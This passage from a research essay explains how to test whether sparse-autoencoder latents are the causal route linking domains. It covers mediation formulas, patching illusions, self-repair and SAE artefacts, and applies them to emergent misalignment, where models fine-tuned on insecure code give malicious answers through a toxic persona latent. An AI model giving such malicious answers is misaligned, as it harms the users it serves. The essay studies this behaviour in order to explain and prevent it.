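Checking whether the links recur in other models has so far been a less decisive test. The same persona latents became active in all the misaligned GPT-4o models that Wang and colleagues used to rank latents, and three harmful adapters changed Nadaf's Qwen model in nearly the same direction. But the models in each comparison started from the same weights. Minegishi and colleagues found an overlap between insecure code and toxic language in all five models they examined, which is better evidence for shared meaning,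 or for subjects that occur together in the training text.

A larger dictionary should split an accidental mixture by subject. It might also split a persona, as it split the "San Francisco" latent, but the resulting latents should still apply across subjects. They would look like the separate latents for toxic characters, satire and sarcastic advice in GPT-4o, although Wang and colleagues did not compare dictionaries of different sizes.

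| Account | Which domains link? | Does the link recur in other models? | Does a wider dictionary split the feature? | Does telling the model that the data are bad break the link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental mixture | Unrelated subjects that rarely occur together | Usually not, because the pairs depend on the starting weights | Yes, into one latent for each subject | No, if training still strengthens the shared feature |
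| Shared meaning | Subjects to which the same character, period or idea applies | Yes, in models trained on similar text | Perhaps, but by kind of character and not by subject | Yes, at least until a prompt recalls the character |
| Shared starting weights | Any subjects, including random noise and digits | Yes, but transfer from one model to another is weak | No clear prediction, because no single feature has to carry the link | No clear prediction, because a new prompt changes the gradients |
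| Token entanglement | Words and numbers whose output directions overlap | Only where the output directions overlap in the same way | No, because the overlap lies in the output vocabulary | No, because the output directions still overlap |

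## What would show that a feature is the causal route?

A feature lies on the causal route between two subjects if a cue from one subject changes the feature's activity, and that change alters what the network does in the other. Four results would show this. The feature's activity must change when the cue changes. Keeping that activity fixed while the cue changes must remove the effect. Setting the feature to the value it usually has when the cue is present must reproduce the effect without the cue. The same interventions on comparable features should have very little effect.

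Ronge and colleagues adopt a two-part standard from Freiesleben for saying that a unit represents a concept: the unit is active on examples of the concept, and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. A unit could meet this standard for scripture even if numbers never activated it, so the standard can't establish a link between scripture and numbers. Finding a latent that fires on both clock times and Bible verses doesn't show that manipulating it would change the output. Switching off the biblical neurons while a model compared 9.8 with 9.11 tested for such an effect, but the random neurons used for comparison were a weak control.

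### The mediation formula

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another, so researchers can hold a feature at the value it has without the cue. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) trace the method to causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't.

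Let c be 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and let F₁ and F₀ be the feature's activity in those two cases. Y(c, f) is the output when the feature is held at f. Then

total effect = Y(1, F₁) − Y(0, F₀)

effect with the feature held = Y(1, F₀) − Y(0, F₀)

share mediated = 1 − (effect with the feature held ÷ total effect)

Medical researchers can only estimate such quantities, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with a single value changed, so they can calculate every term for each pair of prompts.

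The reverse intervention, Y(0, F₁) − Y(0, F₀), tests whether the feature is enough without the cue. It equals the mediated part only if the feature's contribution doesn't depend on the cue's other effects. In the earlier example, a Bible unit activated only with both a decimal number and an old-fashioned phrase. Turning on the decimal unit would have no effect on a prompt without the phrase, but blocking it on a prompt with the phrase would remove the entire effect. The prompts in each pair should therefore differ only in the cue.

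### An invented example

Suppose a latent seems to respond both to numbers written like "3:16" and to scripture. Researchers write prompts in which the number format is present or absent and the biblical subject is present or absent, which gives four combinations. They measure a biblical score, defined as the logit of a biblical word minus the logit of a neutral one. All the numbers here are invented:

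| Prompt | Latent's activity | Biblical score | Score with the latent held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race that took about three hours | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A race that took 3:16 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| A sermon on the Gospel of John | 4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| A sermon on John 3:16 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.1 |

In the prompts about a race, the number format raises the score by 2.0. With the latent held at 0, the format raises it by only 0.8, so the latent mediates 1.2 of the 2.0, or 60 per cent. Holding equally active control latents at their own no-cue values removes only 0.1, or 5 per cent. If the latent's contribution adds to the rest, setting the latent to 3 on the first prompt should raise the score from 1.0 to 2.2.

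The four combinations also show what activates the latent. A latent that responded only to the number format would have activities such as 0, 3, 0 and 3. A latent that responded only to complete Bible references would be active only on the last prompt, so it could not explain why a race time made the output more biblical. The latent in the table responds to the format and the subject separately, as a mixed latent should.

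A mediated share can be high whether or not the mixture is accidental. A latent for Bible references might respond weakly to "3:16" because that string often appears in them, and the table would look much the same. The test identifies a route, but explaining why it exists requires other evidence, such as whether it recurs in models with different starting weights.

The remaining 40 per cent could come from other latents that respond to the same format, or from a latent whose direction overlaps with a biblical one. Attention heads might carry information about the number past the layer where the researchers intervened. Some of the effect might pass through the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or appear only because later layers compensate for the intervention. The shares of several latents need not add up to 100 per cent, because if either of two latents can produce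 the whole effect alone, blocking only one does not reduce it.

### Controls of equal strength

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used matched controls of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They selected latents that were active on nearly all prompts for a task, such as copying a word that had followed an earlier phrase. They then ablated the selected group and compared the result with 20 ablations of groups of the same size whose latents fired about as often and as strongly.

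The tests used Gemma 2 2B and only examples that it normally answered correctly. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which trigger words. Removing nine latents reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while the matched controls left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The difference was much smaller in a copying task with another type of SAE, with accuracy at 95.7 per cent after the targeted ablation and 98.3 per cent after the controls. These results concern groups of latents, so they don't show that each one is necessary.

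A failed ablation is harder to interpret. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing any one of eight selected latents in an image classifier never changed the predicted class. The latents might not matter, or each might contribute a small part of the evidence for a class that other latents also support. A change in the logits would be a more sensitive measure than a change in the predicted class.

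### Activity does not predict effect

Researchers usually choose latents by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether how closely a latent tracks a behaviour predicts the effect of intervening on it. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that a standard selection method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

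In their broader comparison, which covered four combinations of model and SAE, they predicted the direction of each ablation's effect once from the relation between activity and output across prompts and once from gradients. Among ablations that had any effect, the activity predictions had the right sign in 17 to 35 per cent of cases and the gradient predictions in 91 to 97 per cent. The activity measure used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier ones. The low figures therefore don't necessarily mean that the predictions had the wrong sign.

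Observations alone can't show that a feature is the causal route, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, and every prompt produces a point on the first axis, such as (1, 0) or (3, 0). The output could be x₁ or x₁ + 5x₂, since both formulas fit every prompt when x₂ is always zero. But steering by 1 along the second axis has no effect under the first formula and raises the output by 5 under the second. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their data, almost all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the activations varied, partly because they compared groups of at most eleven prompts.

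#### Different effects in different contexts

A latent that has a real effect may still affect each prompt differently. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this. They removed a latent on up to 64 prompts that activated it and recorded how the logits changed across the whole vocabulary. If the latent always had the same kind of effect, these changes would point in the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1.

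Among latents chosen for their role in recalling a city's country, 10,632 across three types of SAE had enough data to analyse, and only 25 of these moved the logits in one consistent direction. About 19 per cent had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions, and about 80 per cent fitted no simple pattern. Latents for copying and similar operations also rarely had a single direction, with only three of 239 selections doing so. This makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different tokens.

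Removing a latent always subtracts the same direction from the activations, scaled by the latent's activity. The effect on the output can still vary because later layers respond differently depending on the rest of the prompt. For example, a latent could raise the probability of biblical words in a sermon but not in a race report. Averaging the mediated share over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference, so researchers should calculate it separately for each subject.

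The analysis also has limits as a test for polysemanticity. Hoang and colleagues sometimes found several distinct clusters of effects, but they warn that these might reflect the wording of the prompts or the position of a token rather than different meanings. A latent whose effects look scattered across the vocabulary can also have a consistent effect on one token, such as always raising the logit for "verse" by 1. The study covered one layer of one model.

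### When patching opens an unused pathway

An intervention can create the effect it seems to discover. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ tracks the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

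We can now run the network on an input of 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5, changing the activations only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The difference in h₁ determines how far the patch moves the activations along this direction, which also changes h₂. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though h₁ and h₂ play no part in the network's normal behaviour. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

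They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model correctly continues with "Mary". The researchers searched for directions that encode which name came first and patched them between sentences with the names in opposite orders. One direction was in the neurons of a middle layer, and the other in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the next set of weights ignores, and patched again:

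| Location of the direction | Fall in preference for the right name | Fall without the ignored part | Answers changed by the full patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the middle layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model scored the wrong name above the right one on average. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, as a genuine route should, but the direction in the neurons lost most of its effect, which suggests that it depended on activity that normally has no effect on the rest of the model. Replacing the layer's whole activation slightly increased the right name's lead, which also counts against the neuron direction as a genuine route.

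#### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such patches reveal facts about distributed representations, and that the check can also reject a correct explanation. In the small network, raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the check counts part of the h₃ direction as having no effect on the output, even though h₃ is the genuine route. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8 and keeps 20 per cent of its original effect.

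This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Rescaling it to a length of one restores the full output of 5, but rescaling the unused pathway does too. Without rescaling, the unused pathway keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the genuine route does. The check therefore can't distinguish the two routes in this network, which outputs only one number. GPT-2's layer has 768 outputs, so the check won't necessarily fail there in the same way.

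Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch to the neurons changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers. They point out that a relative fall in preference can be misleading. If a model's confidence in one of two names falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, its preference has roughly halved, but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, and three parts with effects of this size could reverse it. Both points are reasonable, and reporting the change in logits alongside the share of changed answers would address them.

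The disagreement matters less for a simple ablation than for a direction found by optimisation. A latent is inactive on most inputs, so setting it to zero gives it a value it usually has. A search for the direction that best changes the output is more likely to find a pathway the network doesn't normally use, because it selects directions by their effect, regardless of how that effect arises.

### Activations outside the normal range

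Strong steering can cause the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects the output after an intervention. If a latent never exceeds 3 on ordinary text, setting it to 30 may activate such a pathway.

Anthropic's best-known demonstrations used values of this kind. In one described by Ronge and colleagues, researchers set a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its highest natural activity and asked the model for the best way to reach a shop down the street. Its answer changed from "Walk" to an instruction to walk across the bridge. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, steering at the normal level typically changes the output only subtly, while steering at ten or more times that level often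 produces incoherent text.

The most useful value for a test of mediation is the one that the cue produces. In the invented example, this means setting the latent to 3, its activity on the race time. If the biblical score rises only when the latent reaches 20, the latent can't explain the effect of the number format.

Setting one latent to a realistic value can still produce an unrealistic combination of latents. A latent for scripture might always be active together with others for religion or quotation, and activating it alone would put the network in a state it never normally enters. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes how Luo and colleagues trained a separate model on normal activations and used it to move steered activations back into the normal range. This correction could also remove part of the intended change, so researchers would need to measure the latent again afterwards.

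### Compensation by later layers

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures how much later layers compensate for an ablated component. It compares the actual change in a logit with the change expected from the component's direct contribution. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

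The amount of compensation varies greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model does better without the component. A fixed correction, such as adding back 60 per cent to every result, would therefore often be wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the compensation in the task with Mary and John to two attention heads in GPT-2 Small. These heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they lower it less when the earlier heads are removed.

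Some compensation requires no active response from later layers. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final activations by a number S that grows with their overall size. Removing a component usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and the remaining contributions grow. If the component's direct contribution changes by Δ, the logit changes by

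(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ

In an invented example, the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the component contributed 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent increase in the scale hides more than half of the contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that this mechanism may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. In one attention head chosen as an illustration, setting the output to zero raised the scale on every token examined, while replacing it with output from another text raised the scale on about 91 per cent of them.

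This is a reason to replace a latent with its no-cue value instead of setting it to zero by default. Researchers can also repeat the ablation with the later layers held at their original values. Comparing the two results would show how much those layers compensate, but holding them fixed would also block any real effect that passes through them. In the invented example, if later layers restored 0.3 after the latent was blocked, the latent's actual contribution would be 1.5 instead of 1.2, and the mediated share would be 75 per cent instead of 60.

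### Errors that come from the SAE

An apparent route may also reflect how the SAE happened to divide the activations.

#### Different latents from different seeds

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents if they start from different random seeds. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) describes work in which Paulo and Belrose matched latents between SAEs by the cosine similarity of their directions and found that many had no close counterpart. A result that holds for one latent in one SAE could therefore disappear if the SAE is retrained.

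Li tested whether matched latents at least have the same effect. He trained five SAEs for each of three combinations of image network, layer and dictionary size. He ablated a latent in one SAE and, separately, its match in another, then compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was no more than a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the combination. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

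Two latents can write nearly the same direction but fire on different parts of an image. To account for this, Li calculated the error in the layer where he made the change:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two write directions, ρ is the similarity of their activity across the images, and r is the size of the second latent's activity relative to the first's. If c is 0.95, ρ is 0.8 and r is 1, the error is 0.48, which is above the limit of 0.25 even though the directions almost coincide. Predictions from this calculation disagreed with the full test for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs on the first set of images.

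Li studied image networks, so the percentages may differ in language models, but the method would suit the invented example. If the number format affects the output through a particular direction, SAEs trained with different seeds should give a similar mediated share. Researchers may have to combine latents to see this, because one SAE can split information across three latents that another stores in one.

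#### Interpretable latents without a trained network

Heap and colleagues (2025) reported that SAEs can produce interpretable latents even on networks with random weights. A plausible reason is that the text itself contains regularities. For example, the same token enters a random network as the same list of numbers each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it even though the network has learned nothing. A convincing label for a latent therefore isn't evidence that the network uses it.

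Interventions have a similar weakness. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders performed about as well as fully trained ones on some tests of editing and prediction. Li found that no latent in an SAE with random directions matched the effect of a trained one. Both results can hold, because many random directions together may be enough to edit an activation even if none of them corresponds to a single learned latent. Evidence for a causal route should therefore include a comparison with a random dictionary.

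#### Absorption

A latent can also fail to fire on inputs that match its description. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied one form of this, called feature absorption. Suppose one latent responds to words beginning with S and another responds to "snake". Both should fire on "snake". But the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty if the "snake" latent also supplies the information about the letter S, because the general latent then doesn't have to fire on that word.

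The same thing could happen to the number format. A latent for numbers with colons might fire on most clock times but not on "3:16", because a latent for famous Bible verses also writes the number information. Holding the number latent fixed would then remove nothing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the format doesn't matter. Blocking the number direction in the activations, whichever latent wrote it, would avoid this mistake.

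#### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. The SAEs in two of Li's three combinations left about 10 per cent of the variation unexplained. That unexplained variation could account for more or less than 10 per cent of an effect, since later layers may depend heavily on a small part of the activations.

The SAE's reconstruction error can also distort an ablation. Suppose replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowers the biblical score by 0.3, and removing the latent from the reconstruction lowers it by another 1.2. Comparing the final result with the original model would give a drop of 1.5 and wrongly credit the latent with the 0.3 caused by reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues avoided this in their geometric analysis by comparing the reconstruction with and without the latent. In their accuracy tests, they added the reconstruction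 error back after the ablation, which keeps the model closer to its normal state. If a cue still has an effect after every latent that responds to it has been ablated, the reconstruction error may account for the remaining effect.

### Links learned during training

Steering a finished model shows what a feature can do, but not how training linked two domains. Strengthening the toxic persona latent can make GPT-4o answer maliciously, and this could happen whether training on insecure code strengthened that latent directly, through an overlapping feature, or not at all. To explain emergent misalignment, researchers have to intervene during training.

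The mediation formula still applies, with the training data as the cue and the change in the feature during training as the intermediate variable. Researchers train one model on insecure code and another on secure code. The difference in their misaligned answers is the total effect. They then repeat the training with the feature blocked and measure how much of the difference remains.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method that Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks chosen directions in this way. If d is a direction of length one, the ablation replaces each activation h with

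h′ = h − (h · d)d

Blocking direction d during training removes the component along d, so later layers can't use it to reduce the training loss, and no gradient from those layers acts on it. After training, the researchers remove the block and test the model normally.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction for insecure code was (1, 0) and the direction for toxic language was (0.3, 0.95). Blocking the toxic direction changes the code direction to about (0.91, −0.29), which is 95 per cent of its original length. If these are the only directions that matter, a model should therefore still be able to learn insecure code. If it learned the code but not the misalignment, the toxic direction would be a good candidate for the causal route.

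Nadaf's experiment with the persona subspace came close to this test. Blocking the subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment far more effectively than removing it afterwards. Training may have relied on the subspace at first and then spread the change to other parts of the model, in which case a test on the finished model would miss the subspace's early role. But the blocked model also failed to learn its narrow task, so the experiment may reveal little about how the behaviour spread to other subjects.

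#### Changing the angle between two features

Blocking a direction can show that training acts through it, but not that training changed it because of overlap. Blocking a toxic persona would prevent misalignment whether bad advice strengthened the persona directly or through gradient spillover. The correlational evidence from Minegishi and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations either.

A more direct experiment would change the angle between the two features and then repeat the fine-tuning. Researchers could train several copies of a model on ordinary text with an added penalty that pushes the cosine similarity between insecure code and toxic language towards a chosen value. They would then fine-tune each copy on the same insecure code. If the training moves the activations by 5 along the code direction, the spillover formula predicts these changes in the reading for toxic language:

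| Cosine similarity | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | +1.50 |
| 0.15 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −1.50 |

The last row would be especially informative because few other explanations predict that training on insecure code would make a model less toxic. If the misalignment came entirely from a character that both subjects suggest, changing this one angle should make little difference.

The experiment would be difficult in a large model. When a feature's direction moves, every later layer that uses it has to adjust, so the researchers would need to check that each copy still recognises insecure code and toxic language equally well. They would also need to train new SAEs, because the old dictionary might no longer fit. To account for side effects of the penalty, they could change the angle between two unrelated features by the same amount in a control copy. Fine-tuning might also restore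 the original overlap, particularly if that overlap reflects a real association in the training text, so they would need to measure the angle again at the end.

A partial result would still be useful. In another invented example, a copy with an overlap of 0.3 gives misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and an otherwise similar copy with no overlap gives them 12 per cent of the time. If neither copy gives such answers after training on secure code, spillover between these two features accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points, or 40 per cent of the effect.
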